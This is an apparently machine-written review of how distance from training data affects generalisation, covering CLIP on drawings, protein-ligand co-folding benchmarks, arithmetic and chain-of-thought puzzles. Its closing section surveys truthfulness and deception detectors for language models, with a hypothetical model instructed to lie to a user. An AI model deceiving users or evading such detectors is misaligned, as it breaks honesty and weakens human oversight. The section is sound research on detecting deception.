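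The researchers repeated the procedure for five other test sets. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic depictions of ImageNet's objects, fell by 3.4 points after they removed 5.7 million training images. The other four sets contain photographs. For each of these, the researchers removed fewer than 400,000 images, and accuracy changed little. They concluded that high similarity between training and test data cannot explain CLIP's performance, and suggested that the size and diversity of the training data lead it to learn more general features.

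The first half of that conclusion is right if "similarity" means similarity to the closest training image. After the removal, ImageNet and the reduced collection were equal by that measure, and accuracy still differed by about 30 points. But the researchers acknowledged that the experiment didn't show that CLIP could recognise sketches without training on any. They left open whether CLIP could learn to recognise a sketch of a dog by combining sketches of cats with photographs of dogs.

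### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues set out to remove the whole domain. They call drawings, paintings, clip art and other stylised pictures "renditions", and photographs and realistic computer renders "natural images". They separated the two mainly by texture. A picture with fine texture, such as the individual hairs of a dog, counts as natural, while one with flat or simplified texture counts as a rendition. They label pictures with elements of both or neither "ambiguous", such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand.

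One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of them. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images a classifier accepted belonged to its category. Because this was so strict, the classifier for natural images accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set. The classifiers labelled 57 million images in LAION-200M as natural and 16 million as renditions, and left the other 64% unassigned.

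The team then trained CLIP on several sets of 57 million images. The usual test sets also mixed natural images with renditions (about a tenth of a sample from one set of "paintings" consisted of natural images), so the team used the classifiers to clean those too. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
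|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. The amount of training data and the test stayed the same, so CLIP had done badly on renditions mainly because it hadn't trained on any, rather than because they are harder to recognise.

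Cleaning the test sets also lowered the rendition score of the model trained only on natural images by about four points, from 21.98%. The model trained with 13 million renditions scored almost the same on the original and cleaned versions. Some of the apparent transfer to renditions probably came from correctly classifying photographs that didn't belong in the test.

### Why both results can be right

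Using the strict classifiers, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues also found that 11 to 13 million of the about 16 million clear renditions in LAION-200M were still in the reduced training sets from 2023. In the later experiment, training on about that many raised accuracy on renditions from 17.81% to 40.78%. By the same strict standard, ImageNet's training set contains only about 5,000. Given the later results, one would expect only a small fall in accuracy in the earlier study.

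The presence of other renditions in the training data therefore explains much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions, while near-duplicates of the test images explain little. A network can learn something about drawings from a drawing of a horse, even if that drawing is no closer to a test drawing of a dog than some photograph of a dog is. Nearest-neighbour similarity does not capture this because it depends only on the closest training image.

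It would follow that CLIP can combine a style learned from some objects with an object learned in other styles. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which objects appeared in which styles in CLIP's training data. They always tested on sketches of the same group of objects, and every training set included photographs of those objects. They varied the rest of the training data while keeping the total size comparable.

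| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of other objects among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

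With no sketches of the tested objects in its training data, CLIP's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 36.9%, about 70% of the way to the score it reached with such sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kind of combination may be the main reason accuracy held up so well in the 2023 experiment, though they note other factors could have contributed.

In the third row, adding sketches of other objects made CLIP slightly worse at sketches than training on no sketches at all. The researchers attribute this to a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a limited group of objects, the network can learn that sketches belong to that group and then give one of those names to a sketch of something else. When they replaced these sketches with ones of objects outside the list of possible answers, accuracy rose by 8.8 points, as expected under this explanation. The replacement sketches came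 from a different collection, however, so the change of objects may not account for the whole rise. Training data from the test domain can therefore reduce accuracy if it creates a misleading link between style and label.

Having the domain in the training data doesn't always help with new objects either. The same study included Quickdraw, a set of crude doodles. CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles of objects that it had seen as doodles in training, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects, although it had seen those objects in several other styles. The neurons that mattered most for recognising each style overlapped less between doodles and the other styles than among the other styles. Kempf and colleagues take this to mean that CLIP had learned a largely separate way of handling doodles, which it couldn't apply to new objects, though the evidence for this is correlational.

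### How far the 2024 conclusion extends

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains. This conclusion goes beyond what they measured.

A score of 17.81% is low, but guessing would get less than 1%, because the rendition test sets have between 200 and about 1,000 classes. The model trained on natural images had therefore learned something that carries over to drawings. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The researchers accept that CLIP generalises slightly. Their data are evidence that similarity has a large effect on accuracy, but also that failure on an unfamiliar domain is not inevitable.

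The strict filtering also removed ambiguous pictures that could connect the two domains, such as a photograph of someone holding a drawing. The researchers expect such mixed pictures to help a great deal, but they didn't test this. A model trained on a collection that included them but no renditions might therefore score considerably higher than 17.81%. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the training set with 13 million renditions had no ambiguous images either. On the other hand, if the classifier mistakenly left some renditions in the "natural" set, the true score without any renditions would be even lower.

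The researchers also didn't control which objects appeared in each domain. If the 13 million renditions showed more of the tested objects than the photographs they replaced, part of the gain would be due to the objects and not the style. That part is probably small, because seeing more of the tested objects should also have raised accuracy on natural images, but that accuracy fell slightly.

All the CLIP models in the 2024 study had the same small architecture, ViT-B/32, and trained on at most 57 million images, about a seventh of what OpenAI used. The researchers argue that dataset size matters little here, because whether the training sets had 4 million images or 57 million, accuracy on most rendition test sets was about 40% of what a model trained on an equally large random sample achieved. This is decent evidence that the result holds for somewhat larger sets, but it doesn't rule out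 a change at billions of images. Kempf and colleagues mainly used a ResNet-50 image network, and they saw the same overall pattern with two other architectures and with a different training objective. Their training sets were even smaller, with base collections of about 0.5 to 10 million images, and they write that they lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment at LAION's scale.

Photographs and renditions are also only one pair of domains, and a different kind of shift gave a more optimistic result. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from bent vertical strips or from small, unrelated pictures of similar colour. They compared image collections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the difference between the averages and spreads of two sets of embeddings. The FID from LAION was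 about 70 for their distorted images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They tested 58 models, along with 19 people in a laboratory who sorted the same kinds of images into 16 classes. The distortions were hard for most models, but the best models matched or beat the best people.

That is a success on images that probably had few close counterparts in training. But models scored lower on these images than on the more familiar ImageNet-C, so it doesn't show that distance is harmless. The researchers inferred that the images were unfamiliar partly from those low scores, so it would be circular to use the scores as evidence that unfamiliarity causes low scores. The FID doesn't have this problem. The test images were also distorted ImageNet photographs, and many of the models had trained on ImageNet, so the objects were familiar even if the distortions weren't.

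### General features or nearby examples

Researchers often recommend diverse training data as a remedy for distribution shift. Varied examples might force a network to learn features that hold everywhere, such as the shape of a dog rather than the texture of its fur. Or they might only make the training set more likely to contain something similar to the test data. In the second case, diverse data would not help with a domain that nobody thought to include.

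The effects of diversity and similarity to the test set are hard to separate, because adding training data can never lower a test image's similarity to its nearest training image. More diverse training sets therefore tend to be closer to any test set, so a correlation between diversity and accuracy could be due to either.

Lin and Heckel trained networks to reconstruct magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from a quarter of the usual measurements, which makes scanning faster. They used 13 training datasets from different scanners and parts of the body and tested the networks on four other datasets. These networks did much better on the new datasets than networks trained only on the largest standard collection of knee or brain scans, and did as well on that collection's own scans. On one of the new datasets, the best type of network performed almost as well as one trained on that dataset.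 But the more diverse training data was also more similar to the test scans, and similarity correlated strongly with performance. Lin and Heckel suggest that diversity helps by making the test data less different from the training data.

One of Lin and Heckel's smaller experiments suggests that generalisation depends on more than how close the training data is to the test data. They trained networks to reconstruct knee scans from a half, a quarter, an eighth or a sixteenth of the measurements, and tested them on scans with a third of the measurements, a fraction none of these networks had trained on. On a scale of image similarity where 1 means a perfect reconstruction, the best network trained on a single fraction scored 0.906. A network trained on all four scored 0.912, and one trained on thirds scored 0.921. The fractions closest to a third are a half and a quarter, and each had its own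 single-fraction network, so the combined network had no closer data to learn from. It may have done better because its training data lay on both sides of the test case. The gain of 0.006 is small, but larger than the 0.001 difference that Lin and Heckel treat as negligible.

They also found that networks trained only on scans without visible disease reconstructed lesions as accurately as networks whose training data included lesions. Lin and Heckel suggest that this is because reconstruction depends on small local patterns, and the patterns that make up a lesion also occur elsewhere in healthy brains. If so, the diseased scans would look unfamiliar to a doctor, but the network had already been trained on the local patterns it needed to reconstruct them. The same training would not have been enough for a network that had to name the disease.

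The CLIP experiments separate the two mechanisms a little better. In the 2023 study, nearest-neighbour similarity was the same for both training sets, yet the model trained on the larger, more diverse set still did far better, so having a very close example isn't necessary. The 2024 study suggests that much of this benefit came from millions of other renditions, which are nearby in style if not in content. In the experiment by Kempf and colleagues, adding clip art and paintings to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, even with no sketches in training. The model may have learned a general feature, or clip art may be closer to a sketch than a photograph is. When the researchers added the styles one at a time, some helped a lot and others slightly lowered accuracy, so variety alone isn't enough. Lin and Heckel cite earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, who likewise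 found that combining data sources for CLIP can make it less robust than using the best single source.

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) considers models that start from CLIP-style pretraining and then train further on particular domains. It reports that success on a new domain depends more on how well the pretrained model already matches each image to the name of its class than on how similar the image is to the pretraining images. Measuring this match should be useful for finding the examples on which a model will struggle. It is less satisfying as an explanation, because CLIP classifies images by matching them to class names, so a good match largely means that the pretrained model already gets the image right. The finding doesn't explain what in the pretraining data made that possible.

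Similarity between datasets can't be the whole explanation, because performance on new data can change while both datasets stay the same. Lin and Heckel trained a network on one type of brain scan and tested it on knee scans throughout training. It improved on both for the first 15 passes through the data, then got worse on knees while still improving slightly on brains. They recommend stopping training early, which reduces accuracy on familiar scans only slightly.

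## Accuracy by distance from training data in language models and protein structure prediction

The CLIP experiments needed a new training run for every change to the data, and few researchers can afford that for a large model. A much cheaper method is to take a finished model, sort the test items by their distance from its training data, and compare accuracy on near and far items. This shows only a correlation, since the far items may be harder for other reasons. Researchers can check for this with proteins, because the training data is public and has dates, and older programs attempt part of the same task without learning from past examples in the same way.

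### A benchmark of 2,600 protein complexes

Most drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. Such a molecule is called a ligand, and the way it sits in the pocket is called its pose. Co-folding methods are neural networks that predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures.

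*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four co-folding methods with similar designs: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. All four were trained on structures released by 30 September 2021. The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, consists of 2,600 complexes (proteins with their bound ligands) released after that date.

To measure how similar a test complex is to a training complex, the researchers multiply two numbers:

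similarity = 100 × (pocket coverage) × (SuCOS).

Pocket coverage is the fraction of the amino acids around the test ligand that align with amino acids around the training ligand. SuCOS measures how much the two ligand poses overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. If 80% of the pocket aligns and the SuCOS score is 0.5, the similarity is 80 × 0.5 = 40. Each test complex gets the score of its most similar training complex, so this is a nearest-neighbour similarity. Unlike the measures described earlier, it compares answers as well as inputs, so computing it requires the true pose. A program that copied the pose from the closest training complex would, almost by definition, do well at high similarity and badly at low similarity.

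A prediction counts as a success if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted ligand atoms and their true positions is less than 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres), and if a score from 0 to 1 for how well it reproduces the distances between ligand and protein exceeds 0.8. The second condition excludes the 8.3% of predictions that put the ligand in the right place but give the pocket around it the wrong shape. Each method made 25 predictions per complex, and the researchers evaluated the one with the method's highest confidence score.

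All four methods succeeded less often on less similar complexes. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear and notes that success rates below a similarity of 80 differ noticeably from the 80–90% that most co-folding studies report. For similarities under 20, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives success rates of 28.9% for AlphaFold 3, 27.8% for ESMFold2, 21.1% for Protenix and 15.6% for OpenDDE. Those rates come from only 90 ligands, so each has a standard deviation of four or five points. This makes the order of the methods uncertain, but the difference between the highest and lowest similarities is far too large to be sampling noise.

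The average over the whole benchmark hides this, because most of the new complexes resemble ones in the training data. About 75% of the ligands have a similarity above 50. In a version of the benchmark with 2,073 complexes, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* lists 76 with a similarity below 20 and 477 above 80. The common practice of testing only on structures released after the training cut-off therefore mostly tests a model on structures close to those in its training data.

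Škrinjar and colleagues checked several other explanations. The trend remained when they kept one complex from each cluster of similar ones, so a few heavily studied proteins do not cause it. It also remained for pockets of different sizes. The successes at low similarity turned out to be mostly ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as cofactors, which occur in many unrelated proteins. Once the researchers removed those, the relation between similarity and success became more nearly linear. (Reviewers writing for PREreview pointed out that AlphaFold 3's developers chose between versions of the model using structures from after the cut-off. If some of those are in the benchmark, AlphaFold 3's scores may be slightly too high.)

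### Whether unfamiliar complexes are harder

Classical docking programs take the protein's structure as given, try many poses of the ligand, and score each one with an approximate formula for the physical forces. People have tuned some constants in these formulas to known complexes, but the formulas have too few constants to store thousands of poses. If complexes far from the training data of co-folding methods were inherently harder, docking should do worse on them too.

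Škrinjar and colleagues ran a docking program with the true protein structure and pocket location, and scored the best of its 25 poses. Its success rate was roughly the same at every level of similarity. They conclude that the dissimilar complexes are not particularly difficult "from a physics perspective".

That rules out only one kind of difficulty. Proteins change shape when a ligand binds, and the docking program received the pocket in the shape it takes with that ligand bound. Finding that shape may be the hard part. *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success* (Suri, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested three proteins involved in Alzheimer's disease. GNINA, a program that combines classical search with a learned scoring function, found a correct pose for 87.7% of ligands when it had the matching protein structure and for 13.5% when it had a structure of the same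 protein from another experiment. When Škrinjar and colleagues docked ligands into protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, success again depended on similarity to the training data. AlphaFold 3 may get some pocket shapes wrong because they differ from its training data, or because they are hard for any method to predict.

A second comparison used docking without the true structure. In *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, Morehead, Giri and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy correlated with similarity to the training data for every learned method they tested, but not for a classical combination of programs that had to find the pocket itself in a predicted protein structure. This control is fairer, but it has only 41 complexes, and the classical programs were less accurate overall, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

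Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026) got a different result in *MIRAGE*. They compared 50 complexes whose protein family had no other structure in the public data with 50 from families with many structures there. The table gives the share of ligands that each program placed correctly. The classical program is smina.

| Program | Large families | No relatives |
|---|---|---|
| smina | 86% | 62% |
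| SigmaDock | 80% | 52% |
| DiffDock-L | 54% | 18% |
| Boltz-2, protein sequence only | 66% | 2% |
| Boltz-2, with related sequences | 66% | 46% |

The success rate of smina fell by about 24 points, although it learned nothing from these families during the experiment, so the isolated proteins were harder, at least for docking. The neural networks SigmaDock and DiffDock-L received the same protein structures as smina, which makes the comparison fair. SigmaDock's fall was only four or five points larger than smina's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 complexes per group. DiffDock-L's was 12 or 13 points larger. On these figures, greater difficulty could account for nearly all of SigmaDock's fall and about two-thirds of DiffDock-L's.

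The docking results of Škrinjar and colleagues don't contradict those from *MIRAGE* outright, because the number of relatives a protein has and the similarity of a pose to its nearest neighbour are different quantities. But anyone who attributes a whole decline in accuracy to unfamiliarity is probably overestimating its effect.

### Missing input and the number of relatives

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment that changed what Boltz-2 received as input while leaving the network and the test complexes alone. Co-folding methods usually get an alignment of the protein's sequence with sequences of related proteins, including many whose structures nobody has determined. Positions that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein, so the alignment contains information about its shape. Adding the alignment raised success on isolated proteins from 2% to 46%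 and left success on large families at 66%. Boltz-2 had apparently learned how to use evolutionary information on proteins that have few relatives in the training data. Much of its failure without the alignment was a lack of information about the protein in hand. (This can't explain the trend in Runs N' Poses, where all four methods received alignments.)

The 2% is also remarkable because the test complexes were probably in Boltz-2's training data. Every complex in the *MIRAGE* test dates from 2019 or earlier, and Boltz-2 trained on structures released up to June 2023. Walters describes a similar case from a study by Nittinger and colleagues, which covered 16 proteins that each have a main pocket and a second, less common binding site. All the structures dated from before 2021. When Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1, it placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but put most of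 the second-site ligands more than 10 ångströms from where they belong. Nittinger and colleagues found that co-folding methods often put the second-site ligands in the main pocket. An exact copy in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee success if most of the training examples for that protein show ligands binding somewhere else. Nearest-neighbour similarity would be perfect in all these cases, but it doesn't reflect those other examples, just as it didn't reflect the millions of other drawings in CLIP's training data.

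A small study by Masters and colleagues, which Walters also describes, gives more direct evidence of recall. They replaced every amino acid close to the ligand in three proteins, either removing most of the contacts or filling the pocket with bulky groups. AlphaFold 3 still placed each ligand within 2.3 ångströms of its original position. The altered proteins resembled proteins in the training data, but the original ligand positions were no longer physically plausible.

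*MIRAGE* tests how the training data affects predictions of how strongly a ligand binds. The researchers trained a random forest, a simple model that averages many decision trees, on the protein alone. The correlation between its predictions and the measured strengths was about 0.64 when the training data could include other members of a test protein's family, and between 0.25 and 0.33 when it could not. Since the model had no information about the ligand, it must have relied on recognising proteins. This result is causal because the comparison changed the training data itself, but it concerns a forest and not a neural network. The evidence for a neural network, Nesso-1, is only correlational. The correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.45 higher in large families than in isolated ones, while a forest trained without the test families showed no such gain. Yazdani-Jahromi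 and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't separate memorisation from other kinds of difficulty that vary between families.

### Co-folding successes far from the training data

The decline with distance differs between models. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, says that its newer system IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the least similar part of Runs N' Poses (50% against 23.3%, according to Clinical Laboratory International). Scientific American quotes the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi as saying that the company "must've done something pretty novel". However, the company tested its own proprietary system, and the similarity scores compare the complexes only with public structures from before October 2021. If IsoDDE trained on later or private data, some of the "dissimilar" complexes may have been closer to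 its training data than their scores suggest. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that a better design can recover much of the lost accuracy.

More data of the usual kind has helped less. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1, so more of the test complexes had a close relative in the training data. But Škrinjar and colleagues saw no clear improvement in accuracy when they compared complexes with the same level of similarity to the training data.

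*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on ligands of a single coronavirus protein, using only structures determined after the training cut-offs. Each method placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their experimental positions. This suggests that the methods generalise reasonably well to new ligands, but the study did not test them on new proteins.

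In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a method's 25 predictions for one complex agree with each other. This agreement separated correct from incorrect top predictions better than every measure of similarity to the training data that they tried. Its AUROC averaged 0.866 across seven methods, against 0.757 for a standard confidence score. Calculating it doesn't require the true pose, so a chemist can use it on a new protein.

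### Number frequency and arithmetic

In 2022, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues studied language models whose training text was public. They counted how often particular numbers and other terms occurred in that text and compared the counts with the models' accuracy on arithmetic and unit conversion. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of terms than on the least frequent tenth.

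Those models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the effect, but the study still illustrates what frequency can and can't explain. A method that had fully mastered multiplication would be no more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, and 20 × 30 is an easier sum than 23 × 37 for people as well as networks. Nobody changed the frequencies in the training text and retrained the models, so the study shows a correlation but not how much of it is due to difficulty. An experiment could test this by making an awkward number common in the training text and checking whether the models get better at sums with that number.

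### Chain-of-thought reasoning on letter puzzles

Language models often do better on problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether this ability extends beyond the training data. They trained models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters so that they could control the training data completely.

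The puzzles use two operations. R moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. S moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the steps and the final answer. When training and test used the same pairs of operations, the models got both right in 100% of cases. When they trained on RR, RS and SR and were tested on SS, they wrote the correct steps every time but almost always gave a wrong answer, so they got both right in 0.01% of cases.

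This is a real failure to generalise, since the training problems contain enough information to work out what S does. The result is also causal, because the researchers chose the training data. Two other conditions in the study are less informative. In those, the models trained only on RR and scored 0% on a test that included S, but their training contained no information about what S means. This is the earlier case of inputs whose labels could be anything, and a person with the same training would also have scored 0%.

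Measured accuracy also depends on what is scored. Models trained only on RS and tested on SR gave the correct answer in 100% of cases, because the two operations produce the same string in either order. But they wrote the steps in the order they had learned, so their score for steps and answer together was 0%. Which score is more relevant depends on whether one wants answers or faithful explanations. Zhao and colleagues reasonably take the result as evidence that the written steps can follow a learned pattern instead of the problem.

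Models trained on strings of four letters were tested on strings of two to six. They performed excellently at four letters but failed to produce exact solutions even at three or five, tending to add or remove letters until the output matched the training length. Another experiment varied the mix of one-step and longer problems while keeping the total amount of training data the same. Including more one-step problems improved one-step reasoning but harmed two-step reasoning.

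The format tests used questions with symbols inserted, deleted or replaced. Performance fell further with more changes, and insertions reduced it the most. Changes to the letter string or the names of the operations reduced it much more than changes to the rest of the instructions. This larger drop is less clearly an effect of unfamiliar format, because replacing a letter in the string also removes information the model needs.

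The models had failed on a kind of problem missing from their training data, but they quickly learned to handle it after fine-tuning in which about 0.015% of the data was of that kind. Zhao and colleagues rightly read this as evidence that similarity between training and test data matters. The result also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed, and that a small gap in the training data can make a network look much less capable than it is.

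### From small models to frontier models

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. Size alone therefore doesn't remove the effect within that range. There are several reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to the strongest current models.

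Training a model from scratch on three pairs of operations gives it little pressure to represent S as a separate operation that it can apply twice, because memorising three procedures fits the training data equally well. A general language model has been trained on thousands of operations in many combinations, including computer programs that apply one function repeatedly, and this variety favours learning the parts separately. Kempf and colleagues' results with CLIP are consistent with this. Fine-tuning a large model on the puzzles only partly addresses this point, since narrow fine-tuning can teach a model to produce one fixed pattern.

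Developers also train frontier models extensively on problems with checkable answers and let them write long solutions in which they can correct mistakes. The small models in the puzzle study had no such training. The training data of most frontier models is secret, so outsiders can't tell how far a given question is from it, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments show that a shift in task or length can cause reasoning to fail, but not how often this happens in a model with much broader training.

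Theory does not fill the gap either. Zhao and colleagues derive a bound on test error from the total variation distance, but like the earlier limit based on that distance, this bound gives no guarantee for problems that never occur in training.

### Rules that extend beyond the training range

Some networks learn a rule that works far outside their training range. In *Position coupling* (2024), Cho and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers of up to 30 digits, and the models could then add numbers of up to 200 digits. Ordinary models usually fail this test. The successful models differed in that digits of the same place value, such as the hundreds digits of the two numbers and of their sum, were given the same position label. Zhao and colleagues reasonably cite this as a sign that good generalisation in arithmetic depends on building the right bias into the model. The long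 sums were equally far from the training data for both kinds of model, so distance alone didn't determine the outcome.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers had kept the problems secret, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. This is strong evidence that large models can do more than repeat stored answers.

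Success on new Olympiad problems is weaker evidence about distance, because a new problem can closely resemble older ones, just as a newly released protein complex can. Olympiad problems have to be solvable with known techniques, and decades of earlier problems and solutions are on the web. A new problem may combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, and the small models in the letter puzzles failed on such combinations, so solving one is a substantial achievement. But nobody can place the problem on a scale like the one for proteins without measuring how similar it is to the closest examples in the training data.

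Previously unsolved problems avoid part of this difficulty, since no training text could contain the solution. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a set of 512 points for a problem in combinatorics where the largest known set had 496. It used a language model to propose a very large number of short programs, ran each one, and built on those that scored best. Most of the proposals were useless. So a model with low accuracy on a problem can still produce something better than anything in its training data, if a reliable check picks out the rare success.

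## Truthfulness detectors and their two training distributions

Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers often can't tell them apart. A truthfulness detector is a classifier that predicts whether a model's statement is true, or whether the model is lying. Most detectors are probes, which take the language model's activations as input. The language model was trained on its pretraining data and the probe on a much smaller set of labelled statements, and a new statement can be unlike either training set.

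### Building a detector

Researchers start with statements that they know to be true or false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use examples such as "The city of Surat is located in India" and "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic". The researchers run the language model on each statement and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because a token's activations can carry information from the tokens before it but not from those after it. Then they fit a classifier that predicts the labels. The simplest choice is logistic regression:

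p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. If *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, then *w* · *h* + *b* is 1.5 and the probability of "true" is about 0.82. A real *h* has thousands of numbers. The result depends on *h* only through *w* · *h*, so the probe measures how far the activations lie along one direction, which people often call a truth direction.

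*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the average activation first and leaves out *b*. It trains on 70% of each dataset and tests on the other 30%. The model is given each statement either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?" The prompt's wording changes the activations, so it is also part of the detector's training distribution. Haller and colleagues also use a small neural network with three hidden layers, which can separate true from false statements even when no single direction does.

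A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the language model uses this information when it generates text.

### Asking the model for a probability

The main alternative needs no access to activations. One shows the model a statement, asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters. The score, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 as P(True), is

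P(True) = *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B).

If the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.75.

Probes are often more accurate than the model's own answers, but this does not necessarily mean that the model knows the truth and hides it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined where the two methods disagreed in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. In most disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one of three datasets, and the probe also made many errors of its own in that dataset. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on correct question–answer pairs made its own answers more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage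 points.

In a more recent experiment, most of the gap came from the position of the threshold between YES and NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while a probe tested on unfamiliar logical structures had an AUROC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO also ranked the valid conclusions above the invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. All the scores fell on the YES side of the threshold, and moving it raised accuracy to 81% without a probe. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the score difference. These are synthetic tasks and small models, but the experiment shows why one should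 compare a probe with the model's probabilities as well as its written answers.

### Truth, belief and lying

A detector can target whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model is lying. Suppose a model learned from its training text that the Treaty of Utrecht dates from 1712, when the correct year is 1713. If the model answers "1712" to an ordinary question, its statement is false but not a lie. If it answers "1713" because someone has told it to deceive the user, its statement is true, but the model believes it to be false.

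*Telling FIBS* (2026) is about detecting "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model makes but believes to be false, so the deceptive "1713" counts and the sincere "1712" doesn't. Misleading but true statements don't count either, unless the model believes them to be false. The hard part is saying what a model believes. One of the paper's criteria for belief is that the model does well on training text that it could predict well only by treating the statement as true. This test is reasonable when the researchers control that text, but much harder to apply to a random fact from pretraining.

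Truth and popular belief nearly always agree on well-known facts. A detector trained only on such facts could learn either one and get the same score, much as a classifier can learn colour instead of shape when the two agree. Truth and belief differ on popular errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a model makes a false statement because of an association it learned in training, it processes the statement much as it does when recalling a fact. A detector that responds to recall would then classify the false statement as true.

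Lying also depends on who makes the statement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that a model has an internal feature that distinguishes true from false statements, whether or not the model produced them. A detector built on that feature would flag a false sentence that the model was quoting from the user.

The choice of training pairs can make a probe more likely to detect one property than another. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), both halves of a training pair contain the same answer from the model, and only the user's instruction differs, for example by asking for false information. Because the answer is identical, the probe can't use its truth to tell the halves apart. It has to use something else, which might be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the instruction. The researchers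 test the probe separately on honest and deceptive responses and on true and untrue statements.

### Distance from the detector's data and from the model's

Suppose someone trains a detector on correctly spelt English statements about where well-known cities are. A new statement can be close to or far from this training set, and also close to or far from the language model's pretraining data. The table gives an example of each combination.

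| | Close to the pretraining data | Far from the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the detector's training set** | "The city of Lyon is located in France." | A sentence of the same form about a hamlet that hardly appears online |
| **Far from the detector's training set** | "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level." | A status line in a private company's own notation, reporting that 214 software checks passed |

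(Dies and colleagues also use sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". These are close to the detector's training set in form and far from the pretraining data, but they have no truth value, so they can't measure a detector's accuracy.)

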